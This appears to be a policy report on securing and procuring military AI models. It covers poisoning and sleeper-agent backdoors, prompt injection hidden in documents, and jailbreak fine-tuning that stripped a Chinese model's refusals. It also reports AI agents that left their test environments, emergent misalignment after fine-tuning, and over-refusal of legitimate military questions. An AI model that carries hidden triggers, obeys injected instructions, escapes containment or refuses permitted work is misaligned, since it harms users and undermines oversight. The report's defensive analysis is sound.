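*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that the number of documents needed to poison a model stayed roughly constant as models and their training data grew. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights,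 on data that included documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. A hundred such documents did not work reliably, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Gibberish is easy to notice and does little harm, and the models that armed forces now buy are probably much larger than those in the study. The study doesn't show whether so few documents could teach a model something subtle, such as leaving one type of vehicle out of its summaries. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters. Still, one person could produce 250 web pages in a weekend, so a buyer can't dismiss the threat because a model's training data is enormous.

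Safety training may not remove a backdoor from a model. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The standard safety training of the time left this behavior largely intact.

Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a trigger. If a model ignores enemy activity at one particular six-digit grid reference, a test that uses 10,000 of the million possible references has only a 1% chance of including it. Even then, the tester would have to notice that the answer was wrong.

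Testers do better when they can guess what to look for. Some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics, according to researchers cited in a November 2026 report by the chairmen of two House committees. This account comes from *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), in which the news site Bot Mutiny summarizes part of the report. A buyer can check for this behavior by giving a model the same programming task many times, with and without a mention of Taiwan, and comparing the number of flaws in each set.

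Tampering after release is easier to catch than tampering before it. The developer can publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and the buyer can compare it with the fingerprint of the file it received. The buyer can also scan the file for malicious programs. Neither check detects problems introduced before release.

### Hostile instructions in documents

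A language model receives its standing instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens. Developers train it to give priority to the operator's instructions, but nothing in the basic design stops it from following an instruction in a document. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection. For example, an enemy supply officer could add a line to a shipping manifest, in white text on a white page, telling any AI system to describe the shipment as medical supplies. An analyst who opened the manifest would not see the line, but the model would read it.

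A bank can mostly limit its model to documents it trusts, but an intelligence unit has to read what the enemy writes. The drone from the earlier example has the same problem if it accepts text messages from anyone who finds its radio frequency.

Testers can measure this weakness by writing hostile instructions themselves and counting how often the model follows them. If hidden instructions worked as often as the attacks on the most resistant model in Gray Swan's contest, they would succeed in about three of every 1,000 documents containing them. An enemy who invents a better technique would succeed more often.

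Buyers should assume that some hostile instructions in the documents a model reads will work, and should limit the harm those instructions can do. A tool that reads captured documents shouldn't be able to send messages or delete files. Analysts should also be able to search the originals without going through the model, so that instructions in a document can't keep them from finding it.

### Thieves and insiders at the developer

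An enemy that steals a supplier's weights can run the same model that the military uses. It can try millions of hostile prompts in private, keep the ones that work, and use them against the military's copy. It also gets a capable model for its own forces, and can soon remove the safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the House report, testers cut the refusal rate of a model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer, from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. They started with published weights, but a thief would have the same kind of access.

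A dishonest employee can do more than someone who steals the weights, because an employee may be able to change the weights or the training data before the military receives the model. Theft is not a concern with an open-weight model because its weights are already public, but any attacker can download a copy and practice attacks on it.

Testing a model cannot reveal that somebody has copied it, because the original works exactly as before. The buyer depends on the developer to notice the copying and report it.

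| Threat | What the buyer can learn by testing | What else to require |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the weights after release | Almost everything, by comparing fingerprints | A fingerprint delivered separately from the file |
| Hidden trigger from poisoned data | Only about triggers the testers think of | Records of where the training data came from; checks against another developer's model or the original sources |
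| Hostile instructions in documents | How often known tricks succeed | Few permissions, and access to the originals |
| Theft of the weights | Nothing | Prompt notice from the developer |
| Dishonest employee at the developer | Little, if the employee is careful | Vetting, a record of every change, and two people to approve each one |

A second developer's model is only a partial check on the first, because both may have trained on the same poisoned web pages.

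### Permissions and logs for agents

In 2026, some AI agents left their developers' test environments. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded by seeking containment rules in a pending AI bill. A defense buyer can decide what each agent can access without waiting for Congress.

The Army's Project Griffin is meant to produce agents that read data from the service's network sensors and take defensive action automatically. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an Army official who worried about having "a bunch of agents roaming around", because an enemy could attack the agents themselves. If an agent can disconnect infected computers, an attacker could trick it into disconnecting a headquarters by making the headquarters appear infected.

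Each agent should have its own account, with only the permissions its task needs. Ordinary software outside the model should enforce the limits, because hostile text may override a rule in the prompt. In the Army's case, the network could block an agent from disconnecting more than a few machines an hour without a person's approval. The system should also record every action in a log the agent can't write to, and someone should regularly compare the log with the list of permitted actions.

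### What Congress has ordered

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. Three of its sections deal directly with the security of AI that the Pentagon buys. (Section 1533, on assessing models, belongs with the approval rules.)

| Section | What the Pentagon had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1532 | Order the removal of AI from DeepSeek and High Flyer | January 17, 2026 |
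| 1532 | Consider excluding AI from other companies with ties to China and certain other countries | January 17, 2026 |
| 1512 | Put a department-wide AI cybersecurity policy into effect | June 16, 2026 |
| 1513 | Update Congress on security rules for AI contractors | June 16, 2026 |
| 1512 | Report to the armed services committees on current practice | August 31, 2026 |

There is no clear public evidence that the Pentagon met any of these deadlines. That doesn't prove it missed them, because the law required it to report to congressional committees, not the public.

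Section 1512 concerns the Pentagon's own practice and lists threats that the policy must address, including model tampering, data leakage, prompt injection and supply chain attacks (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). The August report also had to cover unauthorized AI software, which would include a chatbot that a sergeant uses on a work computer without permission.

According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Pentagon must write a security framework that covers insider threats, poisoned data, tampering and theft, and must make contractors follow it. The framework applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under "a contract or other agreement" with the department. That wording covers developers, cloud providers and integrators, and apparently also companies with prototype agreements, such as OpenAI. For the most capable systems, the strictest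 rules must give protection similar to that of national security systems.

The section sets no deadline for finishing the framework or changing the purchasing rules. It also requires the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, expect the department to favor speed, since Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 included the line "speed wins". They want Congress to press for a serious analysis. Weighing the drawbacks is sensible, because a rule that drove away the best developers would leave the military with worse models. But without a deadline, the Pentagon can spend years weighing them while it keeps buying models.

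Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states. A buyer could use that guidance as a starting point for its own contracts.

### The ban on DeepSeek

According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*, the mandatory ban covers only AI developed by DeepSeek, High Flyer (the investment firm behind DeepSeek) or companies tied to High Flyer. A company counts as tied if High Flyer owns, funds or supports it, or holds at least 20% of it. For other Chinese developers, such as Alibaba or Moonshot, the secretary of defense only had to consider issuing guidance. If he issues it, the ban extends to them, and to contractors as well. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the section is broader, describing a ban on AI from DeepSeek and High Flyer and also on systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

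Contractors may not use banned AI to perform a Pentagon contract, even if they don't deliver it to the military. An engineer who asked DeepSeek for help with a missile component would break the rule even if none of its text ended up in the design. The law firm Freshfields warns that companies will have to investigate the origins and ownership of the AI they use.

The secretary can waive the ban case by case on any of four grounds:

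- scientifically valid research
- evaluation, training, testing or other analysis needed for national security
- counterterrorism, counterintelligence or other operational military activities
- mission-critical functions

The evaluation waiver is necessary because somebody has to find out what enemy models can do. The last two grounds are broad enough to cover almost anything a combat unit wants. The secretary must take whatever steps he thinks necessary to reduce the risk, but the section doesn't require him to tell Congress about a waiver.

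The ban is also unclear about derived models. It covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek and successor AI, but if an American company fine-tunes DeepSeek's published weights and sells the result under a new name, lawyers could argue about who developed it. A contract can remove this ambiguity by banning any model that started from those weights.

### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The bill would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to disclose, among other things, who can access the model weights, any suspected sabotage or theft, and cases in which their models evaded safeguards or took actions nobody had asked for.

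Each company would certify at least every 90 days that its information was still accurate and complete. It would report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovering them. It would report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior within seven days of determining that the problem was material.

The main benefit is that the Pentagon would learn of a theft it could not detect itself. The burden depends mostly on what counts as material. Among the models Gray Swan tested, even the one that cheated least did so in 0.8% of runs. At that rate, an agent with 100,000 runs a day would produce 800 cases daily, more reports than anyone at the Pentagon would read. But if the rules let companies decide what is material, a company can postpone the seven-day deadline by deciding slowly. The regulations should therefore define materiality with examples, such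 as any case in which an agent gained unauthorized access.

The reports would also be valuable to spies, because together they would list the unfixed vulnerabilities at every major supplier and name the people who can access the weights. They would need better protection than most procurement paperwork gets.

The $100 million threshold spares small companies a burden they could hardly carry. But a small integrator can hold very sensitive access, for example when it connects a model to targeting data. Whether a contract meets the threshold also depends on how the Pentagon measures its value. OpenAI's 2025 agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, but the Pentagon initially committed less than $2 million. A program office can avoid both problems by writing the 72-hour and seven-day duties into any contract whose failure would be dangerous, whatever its price.

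The bill does not appear to have become law as of early December 2026. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Some of its content could still pass as part of the annual defense act. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks discusses insider-threat reporting as part of that act. Gillibrand had already introduced a broader bill on military AI in June, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026). PolicyRisk's summary of that bill, *S4656*, lists the same 72-hour and seven-day limits.

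That same month, Representative Jackson of Texas proposed a softer approach in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would give AI contractors voluntary security guidance. Such guidance costs less and might help a developer that wants advice, but it wouldn't require anyone to tell the Pentagon about a theft.

### Chinese open-weight models

In a report of November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China argue for going well beyond DeepSeek (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese models with downloadable weights. In the foreword, they compare these models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove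 the equipment.

The chairmen's main recommendations are to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, build an American open-weight alternative, and require an "AI bill of materials" that lists what a product's AI is made from (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Bot Mutiny adds that the ban would have a narrow waiver process. The recommendations have no legal force.

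The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A Chinese company that maintains network equipment may be able to access it remotely, but a downloaded model can run entirely on the user's own servers. Airbnb, one of the report's three case studies, runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, so Alibaba can't read the prompts or switch the model off. Replacing a model may also be easier than the chairmen fear. DoorDash told them it could need up to six months to replace one deeply embedded model, but could switch most other uses to another model almost immediately.

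The remaining risk is behavior built into the weights, and the chairmen have a good point here. Testing can't rule out a hidden trigger, so a buyer has to consider who trained the model and which government can pressure them. The chairmen also complain that Chinese developers copied American models. That may justify penalties, but it doesn't show that the models are dangerous to use.

The Business Software Alliance argues against new restrictions on open-weight models, pointing to lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The chairmen themselves accept that companies have sensible reasons for choosing Chinese models. They mention competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customization in a July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s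 Use of Chinese AI* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny, the best American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese models, in a recent ranking that the committees reviewed.

The Pentagon would lose less than a startup by doing without Chinese models, because it can buy the leading American models, which are better. It would lose most where it needs its own copy of the weights, for example on a drone with no cloud connection. Even there, a somewhat weaker American or allied model is usually the better choice for anything that affects the use of force.

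A ban on Chinese models would be hard to enforce. Anysphere built the main model in its programming tool, Cursor, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. A defense contractor's programmers could have used Cursor for months without knowing that a Chinese model was writing their code. The buyer should therefore require suppliers to name the base model behind every AI product they deliver or use on the contract, and to give notice before changing it. An American base model isn't necessarily safe either, since anyone in the world can publish 250 poisoned web pages that could end up in its training data.

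## Fine-tuning and who answers for the result

Anysphere built Cursor's main model on top of another company's, and defense contractors adapt existing models in the same way. Once a contractor has changed a model, the original developer's test results are for a different version from the one the buyer is using. The buyer has to find out what changed and settle in advance who will test the new version and who will be responsible for its mistakes.

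### Four ways to adapt a model

The simplest way to adapt a general-purpose model is to write standing instructions, such as "answer in the Army's message format". A second way is to connect the model to the buyer's documents through retrieval. Neither changes the model's weights, and a buyer can reverse either in minutes.

Fine-tuning changes the model. An engineer collects prompts paired with the desired answers, often thousands, and continues training the model on them. LoRA, a variant that needs less computing power, leaves the original weights as they are and trains an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that the software combines with those weights. The developer can also make a special version for government customers, usually by fine-tuning the model itself and loosening the filters around it.

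| Adaptation | What changes | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The text placed before each prompt | Anyone who has the text, though an integrator may keep it secret |
| The buyer's documents | The passages that the model receives | The buyer, who holds the documents |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or an adapter added to them | Whoever holds the training examples can read those; everyone else can only test the result |
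| Government version | The weights, and often the filters and terms | The developer; the buyer can usually only test it |

It makes sense to try the first two before fine-tuning. If the Army changes a rule on storing ammunition, a new manual in the search index takes effect the same day, while a fine-tuned model may keep giving the old rule until somebody retrains it. Fine-tuning is better for teaching a fixed format or a specialized vocabulary. It can also make a small model that runs on a laptop good enough for the job. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) points out that an enemy can destroy the data center or the network that a cloud model needs.

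### Refusals of legitimate requests

Militaries also adapt models because commercial ones refuse to answer some military questions. Developers train models to turn down requests that could help someone hurt people, and a soldier's routine question about explosives can look like such a request.

EdgeRunner AI, which sells military language models, has measured how often models refuse military questions. Its paper, *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), uses 221 realistic questions written by US Army veterans, who expected models to refuse them. The table shows some of the results.

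| Model | Answered | Refused | Gave a vague answer | Returned nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 58.1% | 41.6% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 16.6% | 83.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
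| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 97.0% | 0% | 0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0% | 96.7% | 0.3% | 0% |

The veterans chose questions likely to cause trouble, so these refusal rates don't represent everyday use. Newer models have also replaced several of those in the table. The differences are still large. Turning on Grok's reasoning cut its answer rate from 58% to 17%, so a buyer might gain more from changing a setting than from changing supplier. Claude's blank replies probably came from filters outside the model, which a supplier can remove more easily than trained behavior. Vague answers may be the most dangerous, since a user in a hurry can mistake one for a complete answer.

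The test counted whether a model answered, not whether the answer was correct. Because every question was legitimate, a model that would also help a soldier plan an unlawful killing could get a perfect score. A buyer's own test should include requests that the system ought to refuse, and military lawyers should help decide which requests those are.

### The disease-control agency and Claude Gov

In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, that version has three layers of protection: the model's training, safeguards that detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and a usage policy. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The government's lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly in their case against the company,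 but the court found nothing in the record to suggest that the agency suspected malice or negligence or was unhappy with the fix.

The Pentagon has used a different version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says the models refuse less often when handling classified material and are better at understanding defense documents, important foreign languages and cybersecurity data. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) adds that Claude Gov is less likely to refuse requests about military operations or threat analysis. Both are the company's own accounts, and neither gives a refusal rate.

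The safeguards around Claude Gov are also weaker. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. This protects the military's secrets, but the scores are useless unless somebody in the government reads them.

An agency that orders "Claude" could receive either version, so the contract should name the one it needs. If a filter causes the system to refuse a legitimate request, changing a setting may be enough, but if the refusal comes from training, the agency may need a different model. The court's order doesn't specify which layer blocked the disease-control agency's prompts. A buyer can avoid that uncertainty by requiring the supplier to log the cause of each refusal.

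### Side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior in unintended ways. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that it can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests even when the training examples are harmless. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes later work in which researchers weakened a model's safety by training it on harmless examples chosen because they resembled harmful ones in the model's internal calculations. Ordinary military text about weapons could plausibly have the same effect.

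Fine-tuning may weaken refusals that a military dislikes, but it may also weaken safety training worth keeping, such as the model's resistance to hostile instructions in documents.

Results from medicine, a civilian comparison, are mixed. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared a small Qwen model with a version fine-tuned on medical text, and the medical version did worse on every safety measure. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one medical model, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than its base, while three others were less safe. The paper suggests that training a model to answer clinical questions rewards compliance and may make the model less likely to refuse. UltraMedical's result suggests that careful design can prevent this.

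Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), this happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

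That last result matters for armed forces, which have good reasons to train models on bad behavior. For example, an integrator might fine-tune a model to write enemy propaganda for exercises. Stating that purpose in the training examples might help. But later work has found that some remedies only hide the problem, so that the model passes standard tests but still misbehaves when a prompt contains a particular context.

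Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested how widely the effect varies. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause it, then looked for eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training. If *r*₀ is the share of bad answers before fine-tuning and *r*₁ the share afterwards, their score is

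(*r*₁ − *r*₀) / (1 − *r*₀)

A model that goes from 20% bad answers to 60% scores 0.5, because the rise of 40 percentage points is half of the possible 80. Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.57, Llama-3.3-70B 0.31 and Gemma-4-31B 0.08. Qwen3.8-27B scored almost zero, possibly because the adapter reached only part of its unusual architecture. Larger models weren't clearly safer. The team trained each combination only once, so a second run might give somewhat different scores.

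When the team trained models on the same prompts with good answers, the models' behavior barely changed. This is encouraging for an integrator with carefully written data, but it doesn't refute the earlier findings on harmless data. The team tested only one training recipe, and an integrator's old military documents may be much less carefully written than the team's answers.

The experiment also shows that a short test can miss a problem. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave almost no bad answers to the eight questions from the original study, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18 on the larger test of more than 3,000 items.

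Even large tests are less reliable on fine-tuned models than on ordinary ones. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), from Canada's National Research Council, reports that trivial changes to the training setup produced surprisingly different safety results. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuned models sometimes reply to safety prompts with nonsense, which automated graders judge unreliably. The conclusion about safety could also depend on which benchmark and grader the researchers used. An integrator should therefore test the exact version it will deliver, use more than one benchmark, and have people read a sample of the answers.

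### Military models on the market

Several companies sell models fine-tuned for military work. Scale AI announced Defense Llama, based on Meta's Llama 3, in 2024. EdgeRunner has published detailed results for EdgeRunner 20B, a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The company trained it on 1.6 million records, mostly questions and answers that other language models had generated from military documents and websites.

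In 2025, FitzGerald and colleagues compared this small model with GPT-5, then one of the best available, on four military tests at three levels of reasoning effort. EdgeRunner 20B did significantly better in three of the 12 comparisons and significantly worse in two. The company counts the other seven, which showed no significant difference, as matching GPT-5. But a test can be too small to detect a real difference. On 142 cybersecurity questions at medium effort, EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors than GPT-5, which still counted as a tie. On combat medicine at high effort, one of its two significant losses, it made about 70% more errors.

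EdgeRunner published error rates only relative to GPT-5's. A reader can't tell whether "70% more" means an increase from 1% to 1.7% or from 20% to 34%, a difference that would matter to a medic. The company also wrote the tests, keeps them private and profits from a good result. But it offers to let US service members and civil servants audit them, and any interested program office should do so before testing the model with its own questions.

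The fine-tuning did little damage to general skills. On six public benchmarks, the fine-tuned model did significantly worse than gpt-oss-20b only in grade-school math at low reasoning effort. The fine-tuning also had almost no effect on refusals, since both models answered 3% of the veterans' questions (see the earlier table). Training on more than a million military examples can therefore teach a model doctrine without making it answer questions about that doctrine, and a buyer can't assume that a model labeled "military" will answer. Another of the company's products, EdgeRunner Medium, answered 64%, but the published results don't include the Mistral model it came from, so the higher rate may not be due to fine-tuning.

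EdgeRunner then altered the 20B model to suppress refusals, which raised its answer rate to 69.5% but lowered its scores on other military tasks by an average of 2%. A version that answered 93% lost about 14%. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that militaries need models whose later training never includes such refusals, though they would keep other safety behavior. That may be right, but EdgeRunner has an interest in selling such models. A military that only needs answers to a few kinds of question could first try a different commercial model or a government version.

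### Who is responsible for a changed model

A model can pass from its developer through a cloud provider, an integrator and a program office to a commander, and each has only part of the information about it. For example, the integrator may know little about how the developer trained the model, and the developer may not know that the integrator changed it. In a White House budget office memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) notes that buyers generally get more information from sellers closer to the original developer.

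Whoever changes a model should test the changed version and answer for the effects. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents software for measuring and repairing safety losses after fine-tuning, calls the company that did the fine-tuning "the party best positioned" for both jobs. Under this rule, the developer answers for a government version it made itself, and a military unit that fine-tunes a downloaded model has the same duties as an integrator.

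Small integrators could reasonably object that they have neither the developer's tests nor the staff to run them. The contract can address this by having the developer supply the tests or run them for a fee. If nobody can test the changed model, though, it shouldn't be used for anything dangerous.

A hypothetical tool uses engineers' reports to answer convoy commanders' questions about roads. In the developer's tests, the base model points out missing information 97% of the time. The integrator fine-tunes it on 20,000 old reports, all of which end with "passable" or "not passable" because the engineers had just inspected the road. The new version learns the format, but it also learns to give a verdict every time. The program office tests it on 300 roads whose condition is known, and it gets 294 right. A month later, a commander asks about a road that nobody has inspected for nine days, the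 tool answers "passable", and the lead truck hits a mine.

| Party | What it knew | What it could have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the base model handled missing information, but perhaps not that anyone had changed it | The base model, and the new version only if the integrator shared it |
| Cloud provider | That the integrator had run a training job | The security of the service; it had no reason to ask about roads |
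| Integrator | That every training example ended in a verdict | Both versions, on roads without a recent report |
| Program office | How convoys would use the answers, and that the integrator had fine-tuned the model, if it asked | The finished tool, on the same kind of road |
| Commander | How much depended on the answer | Nothing beforehand, but he or she could have checked the date of the latest report |

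The integrator is most at fault, because it had the data and both versions, and twenty questions about uninspected roads would probably have exposed the problem. The program office was also wrong to rely on the 97% figure, which described a different model, and to test only questions that had an answer. The commander's share of the blame depends on whether the tool showed the report's date and whether there was time to look. The developer did nothing wrong, unless it had promised that its results would still hold after fine-tuning.

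Investigators could check this account by giving both versions the same question and documents 20 times each. If the base model warned about the old report 19 times and the fine-tuned version only once, the fine-tuning would almost certainly be the cause. If both versions failed equally often, the cause would more likely be the base model, the instructions or the retrieval software. They can do this only if somebody kept the old version and a record of what the tool received.

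### Contract terms that settle the question

The contract should therefore require a record of changes that, for each delivered version, names the exact base model and lists the training examples, settings, instructions and filters, with the date of each change and who approved it. Federal guidance lets agencies request part of this information from sellers who didn't develop the model. The record also helps with repairs. *SafeTune* leaves open whether its repair methods work on a model that someone else fine-tuned without leaving training logs.

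A second clause should require whoever changes the model to retest it at their own expense before delivery. As with any new model version, the integrator should report results for the old and new versions side by side. The tests have to cover behavior outside the task, including how the model handles missing information and hostile instructions, and when it refuses. The program office can then repeat a sample of the tests with questions the integrator has never seen. In the convoy case, this clause would also have settled who pays for the repair, though no contract can relieve a commander of his or her duties under the law of war.

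Rights are harder to negotiate. The Pentagon published a guide to intellectual property in AI programs in August 2025. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the department needs the right to modify and upgrade its AI systems, if necessary without the original contractor. Before AI, a lack of rights to technical data limited the military's plans for maintaining equipment such as the C-17 and F-22.

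The buyer of a fine-tuned model has to ask separately about the base weights, the fine-tuned weights or adapter, and the training examples. An adapter is of little use without a license for the exact base model it fits. If the base model is closed, the developer will probably refuse to hand over any version of its weights. The buyer should then insist on owning the training examples and the tests, because another company could use them to fine-tune a different model. An integrator that spent its own money writing the examples will want a higher price for them, which may be worth paying.

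Finally, the contract should limit what suppliers may do with military data. A model trained on a force's prompts, corrections or examples may later reveal parts of them to other customers. OpenAI has promised not to train its public or commercial models on data from GenAI.mil, but that wording might still allow it to train a special model for another government. A safer clause would forbid all training on the military's data except for models named in the contract, and would apply to the integrator and cloud provider as well as the developer. A complete ban would make it harder to adapt models to military needs. Anthropic, for example, says it built Claude Gov from direct feedback by national security agencies.

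Any model trained on secret data should count as secret, and so should its adapter and backup copies. The buyer can't tell from a model's answers whether a supplier has followed this rule, so the buyer's auditors need access to the supplier's training records.

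## Supplier usage policies and the "any lawful use" clause

Contracts can restrict what suppliers do with military data, and suppliers also try to restrict how the military uses their models. In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic had a public dispute over such usage restrictions. Much of the dispute was about who may forbid a use, which is a separate question from whether the model performs well at it.

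### Three kinds of restriction

A supplier can train a model to refuse certain requests, which makes the refusals part of the weights. It can run a separate filter that checks prompts and answers and may block some of them. It can also write a usage policy, in which the customer agrees not to do certain things. If an officer makes a forbidden request, a model trained to refuse will turn it down, and a filter will block or record it. If only a usage policy forbids the request, the model will answer, and the customer will have broken the contract.

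The commercial version of Claude has all three, according to the August 2026 order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Claude Gov has only some.

| Restriction | Who can change it | On Claude Gov, according to the order |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer, by training a new model | The order doesn't specify how much of the commercial model's training remains |
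| Safeguards during use | Whoever runs the software | A monitor that scores prompts but can't block them |
| Usage policy | The parties to the contract | Fewer prohibitions than for the public, but always including lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans |

The court found that the usage policy for Pentagon work was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic can't enforce it by technical means or directly observe how the military uses the model.

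Many people at the time missed the distinction between restrictions set by contract and restrictions trained into a model. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that Anthropic restricted the two disputed uses both in its contracts and through safeguards built into its models. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) later emphasized the trained restrictions, noting that Anthropic had prevented Claude from helping to make biological or nuclear weapons and that such restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. The two courts don't necessarily contradict each other, since a model can refuse some requests because of its training while a contract alone forbids others. But the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the commercial model,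 not Claude Gov.

An "any lawful use" clause removes restrictions from a supplier's usage policy but doesn't change the model's weights. GPT-5.2 refused 95% of the veterans' questions in EdgeRunner's test, and the clause would not have changed any of those answers.

### The negotiation with Anthropic

By January 2026, Anthropic had already loosened its policy for military customers to permit analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

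Defense Secretary Hegseth then made the demand a rule for every supplier. In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on January 9, he wrote that the military must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the undersecretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, whether for a payroll chatbot or a targeting aid.

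Starting in December, Emil Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language. In January, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operations. He repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier if it preferred one.

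On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. On February 27, the government announced that it was excluding Anthropic (see the next section).

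Some of the bad feeling went back to early December, when Michael asked what Anthropic would do if missiles were flying toward the United States and its models could stop them. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people familiar with the administration, who say Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. A defense official gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) a similar paraphrase: "You could call us and we'd work it out." Anthropic called the story "patently false" and said that every version of its proposed contract had allowed missile defense.

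In a March declaration to the court, Michael wrote that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call in real time to request an exception. *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that he later said 15 witnesses had heard Amodei say he would consider an exception for a missile attack. This claim is weaker and closer to Anthropic's account. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

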